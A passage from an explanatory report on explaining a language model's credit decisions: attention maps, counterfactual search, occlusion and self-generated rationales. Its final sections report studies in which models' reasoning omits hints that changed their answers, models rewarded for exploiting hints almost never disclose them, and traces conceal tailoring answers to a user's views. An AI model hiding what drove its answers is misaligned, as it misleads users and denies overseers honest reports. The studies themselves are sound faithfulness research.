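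Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients aren't a true standard of importance either, and that large numbers of irrelevant words may have lowered the correlations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Training had fitted the attention weights and the rest of the network to each other, they argued, and Jain and Wallace had broken that link by editing the weights separately for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the idea that an explanation has to be the only possible one. They proposed four tests of their own:

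- **Equal weights.** They retrained the networks with the same weight on every word. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news tasks. A network that does as well without learned attention is a poor place to test whether attention explains anything, so they dropped both news tasks.
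- **Repeated training.** They trained each network again from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For short film-review sentences they hardly varied. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which made the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less remarkable.
- **Borrowed weights.** They fixed the recurrent network's weights and gave them to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On diabetes, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the borrowed ones.
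- **A trained imitator.** They trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On long film reviews, one imitator scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902, with weights that differed by 0.405 on average, on a scale that ends at about 0.69.

With the imitators' weights, the simpler network's score fell to 0.503 on diabetes and 0.700 on long film reviews, though it didn't fall on a task about types of anaemia. So ordinary training usually puts weight on words that are useful for the task, but this doesn't show that the original network relied on those words in a particular case.

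The imitators are also weaker evidence against attention maps than they seem. An imitator is a different network and may reach the answer in its own way, so both maps might be accurate. The maps' poor agreement with gradients and deletions, which both sides accepted, is probably stronger evidence against them.

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of tasks. When a recurrent network classifies a single text, it compares each word's vector with one fixed vector learned in training. The weights then act as a gate that lets more of some words through than others. In tasks with two texts, such as a question and a passage, the weights on the passage also depend on the question, and the network needs them.

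The results fit this account. Training with equal weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on film reviews. It lowered accuracy by 41.8 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, to about 34%, which is roughly what guessing among three labels would achieve.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words in a text were relevant to the network's prediction. On film reviews, the judges found the words relevant in 84% of the original maps. When the researchers shuffled the weights, the network still got 84% of reviews right, down from 91%. On simple reading puzzles, the same shuffling cut accuracy from 98% to 24%. The judges therefore found most of the film-review maps plausible, even though the network barely needed the weights.

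### What carries over to transformers

The correlations, and the finding that shuffling attention weights does no harm, may not hold for transformers, which use attention in every layer. Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights in BERT and in a transformer for translation, and performance dropped substantially on every type of task, including single-text classification. The 2019 papers therefore don't support the claim that attention makes no difference in a modern model.

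But attention can be essential to a model without any one attention map being a good explanation of its output. Scrambling attention throughout a transformer disrupts the movement of information between words, so the model should fail whether or not a given map identifies the words behind a given answer. The concern about mixing also applies to transformers, probably more strongly, because they mix information again at every layer, whereas the recurrent networks mixed it before a single layer of attention.

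The comparison between tasks is harder to apply to lending. A credit application looks like a single text to classify, but the prompt also contains a question, and the model computes the query at its last position from everything before it. This resembles the two-text tasks, where attention mattered most, but the resemblance is only a reason to test the attention weights.

### Removing the weights that make no difference

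*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defends attention by explaining how different weights can lead to the same output. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a weighted sum of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The maps look completely different, but the rest of the model receives the same number. Real values are vectors, so every entry of the weighted sum has to match. Some changes to the weights still cancel out exactly whenever the number of tokens exceeds the number of entries in a head's value vectors by more than one. An application of 1,000 tokens easily meets this condition, since a typical head's value vectors have 64 or 128 entries.

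To fix this, Naim and Asher subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the weighted sum, while keeping the total at 1, and call what remains efficient attention. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to one third on each token. On four of the 2019 datasets, they found that replacing the original weights with the efficient ones barely changed the predictions, and they attribute the small differences to rounding. When they altered the efficient weights, the predictions changed much more.

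Their proof that efficient weights are never negative can't be right in general. This matters because people can't easily read a negative share. With values of 1, 2 and 10 and weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the same subtraction gives about −0.04, 0.07 and 0.97. These new weights still add up to 1 and produce the same weighted sum, but the first is negative.

The example with three equal thirds also points to a practical drawback. Naim and Asher report that efficient weights tend to be fairly uniform, and a loan officer can learn almost nothing from a uniform map. Their experiments used the recurrent set-up of 2019 and didn't test modern transformers. Efficient attention removes one source of ambiguity, but only within a single head, and it doesn't show what later layers do with the result.

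### Comparing attention with other attribution scores

Lopardo and colleagues worked out mathematically how attention relates to two other kinds of attribution score. They studied a transformer with one attention layer followed by a simple weighted sum. One kind of score was the gradient. The other came from LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula to them with one coefficient per word. For a long text in which no word repeats, and with a single head, the coefficient is approximately

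LIME score ≈ 3/2 × (αv − α₀v₀)

Here α is the word's attention weight and v is the push of its value vector after the final step of the model. The product α₀v₀ is the weight times the push for the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. If the placeholder has zero push, LIME ranks words by the weight × push column of the earlier table, whereas a plain attention map ranks them by weight alone. A word with zero push then gets a LIME score near zero, however much attention it receives.

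Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and deletions reveal more than attention does, because attention weights are never negative and leave out everything after the attention step. In one of their film-review examples, every method marked "questionable" as important, but only the attention maps ranked "popular" first. Their formula covers only one layer, so it can't be applied to a full-sized model. Both limitations of attention weights still apply to full-sized models, since a deeper model does even more to the vectors after each attention step.

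Eggen and colleagues tested combinations of attention and gradients on BERT classifiers. For each text they kept the 20% of tokens that a method rated most important, masked the others, and checked whether the classifier still gave its original answer. These are the F1 scores for agreement with that answer:

| Method | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
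| Random choice of tokens | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.746 |
| Raw attention | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.897 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.845 | 0.812 | 0.928 |
| SHAP | 0.873 | 0.859 | 0.936 |

Raw attention clearly beat chance, so the weights contain information about which words matter. Adding gradients closed most of the gap to SHAP on two of the three tasks. Attention with gradients beat SHAP on long film reviews, by 0.236 to 0.178, on a different measure: how far the classifier's confidence fell when the important words were removed. Attention with gradients also needs only one run of the model and one backward calculation for the gradients.

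Eggen and colleagues present their method as computing Shapley values from attention. For the version in the table, though, they note that the Shapley formula only rescales the gradient-weighted scores. The improvement over raw attention therefore comes from the gradients. The tests also have a weakness, because a text with 80% of its tokens masked looks nothing like what the classifier normally receives. The tests used BERT classifiers, so a bank that prompts a much larger model for "approve" or "decline" would have to repeat them on its own model.

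All of these methods combine the heads by a fixed rule. A bank with access to the full weights could instead learn how much each head should count. It would delete passages from a few thousand applications, measure how the answer changes, and find the combination of the heads' attention weights that best predicts those changes. The fitted scores would need checking on applications not used in the fitting. They would still only predict the effect of deletion, so they would be useful mainly when there are too many applications to test each one by deletion.

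### What a map can and can't establish

An attention map shows how much one position drew on each of the others in the chosen heads and layers. This is sometimes useful on its own, for example when a developer is studying a head that follows a regular pattern, such as always drawing on the previous word. Attention across all heads and layers can also support a claim that something had little influence. If hardly any weight leads from the job note to the answer, directly or through other positions, the model probably made little use of the note, although a small weight on a large value can still matter.

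A map can't establish that a word caused the answer, or whether the word counted for or against the applicant. It also can't show the effect of information missing from the application, such as savings. If the job note is the darkest part of the map, the bank has reason to run the application again without the note, but it can't yet cite the note in an adverse action notice.

Several signs suggest that a map is misleading:

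- The darkest shading is on the start marker, punctuation or words like "the". Removing these tokens from the picture makes it look more sensible without making it more faithful.
- The caption doesn't say which heads, layers and output token the map shows, or how the analyst combined them. Nobody can reproduce such a map, and the analyst may have picked the most convincing of a thousand.
- The top words change when the analyst switches from the average to the maximum, or moves up one layer.
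- The software stretches the colours so that the highest weight is always darkest. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a weight of 0.02 can then look as decisive as one of 0.60.
- Applications that the model approved produce almost the same map as applications that it declined.
- Deleting the darkest words barely changes the probability of "decline", while deleting some pale ones changes it a lot.

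## Finding and checking a counterfactual explanation

Running the application again without the job note would show whether the note affected the refusal. Counterfactual explanations come from tests like this.

### The nearest input with a different answer

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The lender can give this explanation without revealing how its system works.

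Many changes would turn a refusal into an approval, and most of them are uninformative. Someone with ten times the income and no debts would probably get the loan too. The ideal counterfactual is therefore the changed input closest to the original:

x* = arg min d(x, x′), over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original application, x′ is a changed one, f gives the model's answer, and d measures the distance between two applications. "Arg min" means the x′ with the smallest distance from x. Any x′ that gets the other answer is valid, and the closest valid one is also minimal.

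For models with numerical inputs, Wachter and colleagues search for x* by making this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this version, f gives a score, y′ is the score the applicant wanted, and λ sets the penalty for missing it. An optimiser (a program that adjusts numbers step by step) changes x′ to reduce the sum, and λ increases until the score is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck, so it is repeated from random starting points and the best result is kept. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

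The answer depends heavily on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between one person's value and the median:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Without the division, a change of 1,000 in income would count as a thousand times larger than one missed payment. Adding up absolute changes rather than squared ones tends to give counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

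They show the effect on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-test score. For a Black student with a grade average of 2.4 and a test score of 28.5, they searched for changes that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual raised the grade average to 4.8 and barely changed the test score, because grade averages vary over a much smaller range than test scores, so even a huge change in them adds little to the distance. With the MAD formula, the nearest counterfactual kept the grade average at 2.4 and raised the test score to 35.8.

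Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. But when a counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, that does not show that the network ignored it. The nearest counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although the same network was using it. Similarly, a valid counterfactual about debt payments does not show whether the job note mattered.

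### Searching by trial

An optimiser works by nudging numbers, but a language model reads text, and no token lies a little way from "two" in the direction of "one". The bank has to propose changed applications and try them:

1. Decide what may change. Advice for an applicant should leave age alone, while a check for discrimination should vary it.
2. Propose edits. An analyst can write them, a program can swap keywords or step through values, or another language model can suggest rewrites.
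3. Put each edited application to the model in a new conversation, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and repeat this several times if the model samples its answers.
4. Keep the edits that change the answer.
5. Rank them by distance from the original.
6. Discard the ones that describe an impossible or very unlikely applicant, and, if the applicant is supposed to act on the result, the ones that nobody could act on.

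When varying a single number, the bank can use fewer runs by repeatedly halving the gap between a value that gets approval and one that doesn't. If the model approves the application with debt payments at 38% of income but not at 46%, the bank tries 42% next. This only works if approval becomes steadily more likely as debt falls, which may not be true of a language model.

The bank can run the model to check that a change alters the decision, but it can rarely prove that no smaller change would do so. Twelve features with ten possible values each make a trillion different applications, even without counting different wordings of the free-text note. In practice, "the smallest change" means the smallest one that altered the decision among those the bank tried.

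Distance is also harder to define for the note than for the numbers. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, point out that a good measure may have to combine wording and meaning. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it replaces every word.

### Three valid answers for one applicant

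The invented applicant, with an income of 38,000, debt payments of 46% and two missed payments, has an approval probability of 0.31. Suppose the bank tries three edits, holding everything else fixed each time. The table ranks the edits in two ways. One column uses the MAD formula, with typical gaps of 10 percentage points for debt, 12,000 for income and one missed payment. The other divides each change by the full range among past applicants, which we take to be 60 points for debt, 200,000 for income and eight missed payments.

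| Change | Probability of approval | Distance (MAD) | Distance (full range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt payments at 39% of income | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Income of 52,000 | 0.51 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| No missed payments | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

If we count an edit as valid when it makes approval more likely than refusal, all three are valid. The lower debt payments are nearest by the MAD formula, but the higher income is nearest by the full range, because a few very high earners stretch the range so much that 14,000 is a small fraction of it. Cutting debt payments to 35% would presumably also be valid, but not minimal.

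Neither measure reflects how hard a change would be for this person. Cutting debt payments from 46% to 39% of income means paying about 220 less a month, while raising income to 52,000 means a 37% pay rise. The applicant can't undo missed payments, so the counterfactual about them is of little use to someone who wants to reapply. But it is probably the most useful of the three to someone who never missed a payment and suspects a mistake in the record.

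Which counterfactual to give depends on what the explanation is for, so it can't be decided with the distance formula. Wachter and colleagues think it is often better to give several different counterfactuals than the single closest one, and that seems right here. Giving several also limits a bank's freedom to pick the convenient one.

### Answers close to the boundary

The income counterfactual is valid by a margin of 0.01. That is enough with greedy decoding, but with sampling the model would still decline the same applicant in 49 runs out of 100. The statement "the model would have approved you at 52,000" would then hold only about half the time.

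A bank that can't read the probabilities may not even notice. Suppose it runs each edited application 21 times and goes with the majority. The majority will be for approval about 87% of the time with no missed payments, 64% of the time with the lower debt payments, and 54% of the time with the higher income. So the bank would reject a valid edit quite often, and another analyst repeating the work could easily get a different list. To show that an approval probability p is above one half by two standard errors, the bank needs roughly

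n = 4p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

runs. That is about 65 runs for the missed payments, 620 for the debt payments and 10,000 for the income.

Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect even when the model doesn't sample. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B predict whether people earn more than $50,000, using 50 versions of the same prompt. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the point where they changed from no to yes. The income edit would lie inside such a band, but the original application probably wouldn't.

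One sensible response is to require a margin, such as an approval probability of at least 0.60 in each of several wordings. Of the three edits, only the one about missed payments passes. For the other two, the bank would have to look for a larger cut in debt and a larger rise in income, which would make the counterfactuals more dependable but less minimal. Trying several wordings also helps show whether the model is reacting to the phrase more than to the fact, as it may be if "two missed payments" leads to a refusal and "two late payments" doesn't.

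### Occlusion

The simplest edit is a deletion. In occlusion, a program removes one part of the input at a time and records how far the probability of the original answer falls:

importance of part i = P(answer | whole input) − P(answer | input without part i)

In an earlier example, deleting the missed payments lowered the probability of "decline" from 0.69 to 0.60, so the missed payments score 0.09. When a deletion changes the answer, the shortened application is a valid counterfactual.

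Deleting a fact and changing it are different tests. The model approves with probability 0.40 when the line about missed payments is deleted, and 0.62 when the line says there were none, possibly because it treats a gap in the record as a mildly bad sign. Deleting a single word can be worse because it can reverse a fact. If another applicant's file says "no missed payments", removing "no" leaves "missed payments", and the change in the answer then measures the effect of those two words with their new meaning. It is safer to delete whole statements from applications.

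Occlusion also misses reasons that duplicate each other. If the applicant's note mentions the missed payments again, deleting either mention alone may change nothing, so both score near zero. Deleting statements in pairs would catch this, but it would mean testing 190 pairs for 20 statements.

A bank that highlights the top-scoring word for a loan officer would also want the highlight to stay on the same word after a typo is corrected. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the finance and personnel software company Workday, tested how often the top word stays the same when a text is altered. The study used BERT and RoBERTa, two classifiers of the older "encoder" type, and four generative models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It took 200 texts from each of three public collections (short film-review snippets, full-length film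 reviews and news articles) and altered each text in 18 ways, such as swapping letters, deleting or shuffling words, or translating it into German and back. Across the six models, this gave 64,800 comparisons of the top word before and after the change.

The top-ranked word in the explanation changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoder models and 12.5% for the generative ones. The 70-billion-parameter model was the most stable, at 8.3%. Most of the difference came from cruder edits to the text. Deleting words at random changed the top word in 83% of cases for the encoders and 20% for the generative models, while replacing words with synonyms changed it in only 2 to 3% of cases for either kind. The encoders almost never changed their classification, so a bank could see the stated reason change even though the decision stayed the same.

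Zhang and colleagues warn that a stable method can still be unfaithful, because it can highlight the same misleading word every time. They also can't separate the effect of model type from that of size, since the smallest generative model had more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder. Their rule for ties, which selects the leftmost of the equally scored words, may also make the generative models look more stable than they are. If a model is so confident that deleting any single word leaves the probability unchanged, every word ties and the first is selected both times. They repeated the analysis on cases where the classification stayed the same, but that doesn't rule this out. None of the texts was a loan application, so it is better to run the same test on one's own documents than to rely on the 12.5% figure.

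### Counterfactuals that the model writes

The bank can skip the search and ask the model what would have changed its answer. In one exchange that Randl and colleagues reproduce, Llama 3 8B labels a film review as negative. The review ends by complaining that the film offers only hints of fun. When asked for a version that would get the opposite label with as few changes as possible, the model replaces that complaint with "And indeed, these are more than just hints."

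Researchers test such an answer by giving the rewritten text back to the model and checking whether the label changes. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) reports this test for seven open-weight models on six sets of texts. One set contains 70 made-up decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan or a medical treatment. Five models wrote valid counterfactuals for these 84% to 90% of the time, and the other two did so only 33% and 37% of the time. On tweets about financial news, validity ranged from 65% to 88%.

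Results were much worse on school maths problems, with no model above 13%. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to revise a problem so that its own answer would become 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. If it had answered 25, the counterfactual would have been valid though the answer was wrong, because validity depends only on the model's answer.

The retest has to take place in a new conversation, because a later applicant's case arrives without the earlier chat history. Keeping that history can make the result misleadingly high or low. When predicting people's incomes, Llama 3.3 70B gave the intended answer to 67% of its own counterfactuals in a new conversation, but to 99% when its first answer and the request for a counterfactual were still in the chat. On the made-up decisions, the same context lowered the figure from 90% to 77%.

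A valid counterfactual may still be far from minimal, and measuring how far requires knowing the nearest one. Mayne and colleagues used very small tasks so that they could find it. In one, the model is given only a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000. They tested each model on all 1,920 combinations and found exactly where its answers changed. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, with seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

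When asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, the models gave valid answers on the income task 97% of the time on average, but the changes were often very large. For house prices, where the question was whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 often made the house as large as the task allowed, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. On average, its valid counterfactuals for houses overshot the nearest valid one by 42% of the distance across the whole range of possible inputs.

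When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income task fell to 36%, because most of the edits were too small to change the answer. The few valid ones were very close to minimal, probably because those cases had started near the decision boundary. No model found a true nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task. For the loan applicant, the equivalent would be a choice between "earn 200,000 and pay off all your debts", which would work but is too drastic to be useful, and "cut your debt payments to 45%", which is useful only if it would change the decision.

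Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Sensitivity to prompt wording explains little, since 91% of the invalid counterfactuals they checked stayed invalid under all 50 wordings of the prompt. Difficulty measuring distance can't be the main reason either, because the models trained to reason step by step still failed even though they could pick the nearest of four options almost perfectly.

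The models seem to lack the ability to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no explicit attempt by the model to predict what it would answer, and it often wrote about the classifier as if it were another system. Written reasoning may not reflect the real computation, so this is only suggestive. But telling the model to predict its own answers at each step raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

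Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more optimistic about large models. They tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Validity (the share of counterfactuals that change the model's answer), which they call faithfulness, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Averaged over three prompt styles, validity on film reviews rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. The trend can't continue far, because the largest models are already close to 100% on some tests. In the main results table of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model of a pair also did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they write that the smaller ones tend to do better.

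The edits in Kalyvas and colleagues also stayed fairly close to the original texts, which seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues. I suspect much of the difference is due to the studies using different tasks.

A model can turn a bad review into a good one by replacing "dull" with "engaging" without knowing anything about its own behaviour, but it needs that knowledge to find the exact debt level at which it would approve a loan. A loan application contains both written notes and numbers, and a model may be better at finding counterfactuals for the notes. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't know the nearest valid edit for each text, so an edit that kept most of the review may still have changed more than necessary.

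They also tried a prompt that first asks the model which words led to its answer and then lets it change only those. The resulting edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. But average validity was almost the same, at 63% against 62% for the plain prompt, and for the largest Qwen model on film reviews it fell from 94% to 83%. A loan officer might well prefer the guided version because changing the words a person would change makes the explanation more plausible, even when it is no more valid.

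The remedy is to have the model generate several candidate counterfactuals and then check each one. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mind the Gap*, sampling at high temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more varied. In their experiments this produced valid explanations and was on average 16 times faster than computing SHAP values. If each candidate had an independent 36% chance of being valid, a set of seven would include at least one valid counterfactual about 96% of the time. Real candidates aren't independent, since a model that makes one edit too small to change the decision on an application will probably make more of them, so the bank may need more than seven.

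A self-written counterfactual is an unverified claim until someone runs the changed application through the model. The model writes "I would have approved you at 45,000" without doing this first. If the bank then runs the application and finds an approval probability of 0.41, the statement was false, however reasonable it sounded. The newest models in these studies date from early 2025, and later ones may predict their own decisions better, but the check takes so little effort that there is no good reason to rely on their predictions instead.

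### What a checked counterfactual establishes

Once the bank has run the edited application enough times, it knows that the model's answer for this applicant depends on debt payments when the other facts stay the same. This is solid evidence that neither an attention map nor an unchecked rationale provides, but it applies only to applications close to this one. Another applicant with the same debts and a lower income might need to get down to 30%, or the model might refuse them at any level of debt.

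The result doesn't show how the model reached its decision. A model that applies a cut-off at 40% and a model that weighs debt against other factors could both decline at 46% and approve at 39%. Testing the values in between would help, because a sudden change at 40% suggests a cut-off and a gradual one suggests weighing. But many computations inside the network could produce either pattern.

A valid counterfactual also may not be good advice. The edit that raised income to 52,000 kept debt payments at 46% of income, so it describes someone who pays 23,920 a year instead of 17,480. Few people take on that much extra debt when they get a pay rise. If the applicant's payments stayed at 17,480, an income of about 44,800 would bring them down to 39% of income, the level at which the model approved even without a rise in income. The bank could therefore tell the applicant to earn another 14,000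 a year when about 6,800 would probably be enough.

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent. They defend this by arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain, and that people can still use the counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. This defence is reasonable for someone checking a record, but much weaker for someone using the counterfactual to plan the next two years.

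Some changes would also get the loan approved without making repayment more likely. If deleting the job note leads to an approval, the applicant can leave it out next time and be no better able to repay. And the advice can go out of date, because 39% may no longer be low enough if the bank rewrites its prompt or the provider replaces the model before the applicant returns.

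## Eliciting and testing a generated rationale

The counterfactual about debt payments shows what would have changed the decision, but a loan officer who has to write a letter usually wants reasons. The bank can get some by asking the model to explain its answer. The model will almost always produce a fluent explanation, but checking whether it's true is harder.

### Four texts that can pass for the model's reasons

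Only text that the deciding model wrote before its answer can have influenced that answer, which rules out two of these four:

| Text | What writes it, and when | Could it have influenced the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale after the answer | The deciding model, after "decline" | No |
| Chain of thought | The deciding model, before the answer, because the prompt asks for steps | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | The deciding model, before the answer, because its training taught it to | Yes |
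| Summary of the trace | Often a different model, working from the trace | No |

Researchers use the names for generated rationales inconsistently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats natural language explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning as separate forms. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) counts only text written after the prediction as a self-explanation, while Herrewijnen and colleagues include chains of thought. It is safer to check whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its prediction than to rely on the label.

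When the model writes its rationale after "decline", the text it is continuing already contains that word, so it justifies a refusal, whatever caused the refusal. Dhaini and colleagues used this to produce sample explanations of correct answers to put into prompts. When a model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and had it write a step-by-step explanation, so the model was explaining an answer it hadn't given.

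Asking for reasons can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that requesting an explanation affects how accurately models answer. If the bank normally asks for one word and later runs the application again with "explain your decision" added, it may get reasons for a different decision. Asking in the same conversation, after the original answer, is better, although the model then generates its reasons with "decline" already in its input.

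A chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model reads its own steps before answering. But the model can still read the application when it answers, so the job note can affect the answer directly, without passing through the written steps. The note can also affect the steps without appearing in them. For example, it might lead the model to write three negative sentences about debt instead of one, and those sentences might change the decision.

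Reasoning traces have the same two gaps. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, to train reasoning models to write long traces. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the training does not penalise a trace for omitting a cause of that answer.

Researchers can test whether the text a model writes before its answer affects that answer by changing the text. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting chains of thought short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts text into the trace. One insertion is an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, and a more extreme version gives hatred of humans as the reason. As the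 title indicates, the traces affected the outputs but the models didn't acknowledge it. Even when a trace has steered the answer, the model may not explain that answer honestly afterwards.

According to Anthropic's Claude documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but many current models return an empty field unless the customer requests the summary. Anthropic writes that the summary preserves the key ideas, but customers can't check this without the original. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with summaries on request. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, however, the full text is returned by default for gpt-oss, which is open-weight. A bank that wants to test the raw chain of thought rather than a summary will usually need an open-weight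 model.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of a chain of thought plants a cause and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

Young credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023. They added features to the prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern of positions, or a statement attributing an answer to an authority. These features swayed the models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned the features.

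Young also reports a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that included it, so a thorough-looking explanation was, if anything, more likely to have omitted the hint. Chen and colleagues also studied training in which models learned to exploit hints for reward, and those models disclosed the hints less than 2% of the time.

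Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, using 498 questions on academic subjects. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and had almost no relationship to the number of parameters in use.

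The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint claimed | Share of influenced cases that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data marks this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% |

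The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a fair comparison. The top row of the table is the most worrying for a bank, because credit files often record earlier decisions. A note that the bank refused the same person last year may well sway the model without appearing in its reasoning.

The difference between 39% and Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 should not be read as progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The choice of judge alone can change the figures substantially. Young also scored the same cases with a program that looked for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the main judge,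 Claude Sonnet 4. The program accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentioned the professor but then gave other reasons could therefore pass the program's test and fail Claude Sonnet 4's.

Readers usually see only the model's final reply, not its reasoning trace. Young searched both for words such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Across 10,506 cases influenced by a hint, the model acknowledged the hint only in the trace in 55.4% and only in the reply in 0.5%.

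Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. That seems too strong, because the prompt only told the models to select an answer, and a brief reply has little room for anything else. Still, a bank that keeps the reply but not the trace may lose the only mention of what influenced the model's answer.

### Hints in newer models

Planted hints may no longer change the answers of some of the newest models, which would leave no cases to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore the usual hints reliably, and that Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

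Not every model a bank might use has this problem. In Young's study, the hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers, depending on the model, and Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newer models, had the highest rate. Models also respond to information that isn't an obvious trick.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Their questions called for a judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or as if a software tool had fetched it. They excluded cases where the model took a firm position without the evidence.

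Averaged over the models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the user's leanings, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the evidence. For all 15 models, traces recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when the evidence was raw material than when it was a summary. The gap between message and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

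They also calculate how often a reader would miss the influence altogether:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the evidence × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half of the answers follow the evidence and 40% of those record the decision, the share of all answers that follow the evidence without recording the decision is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

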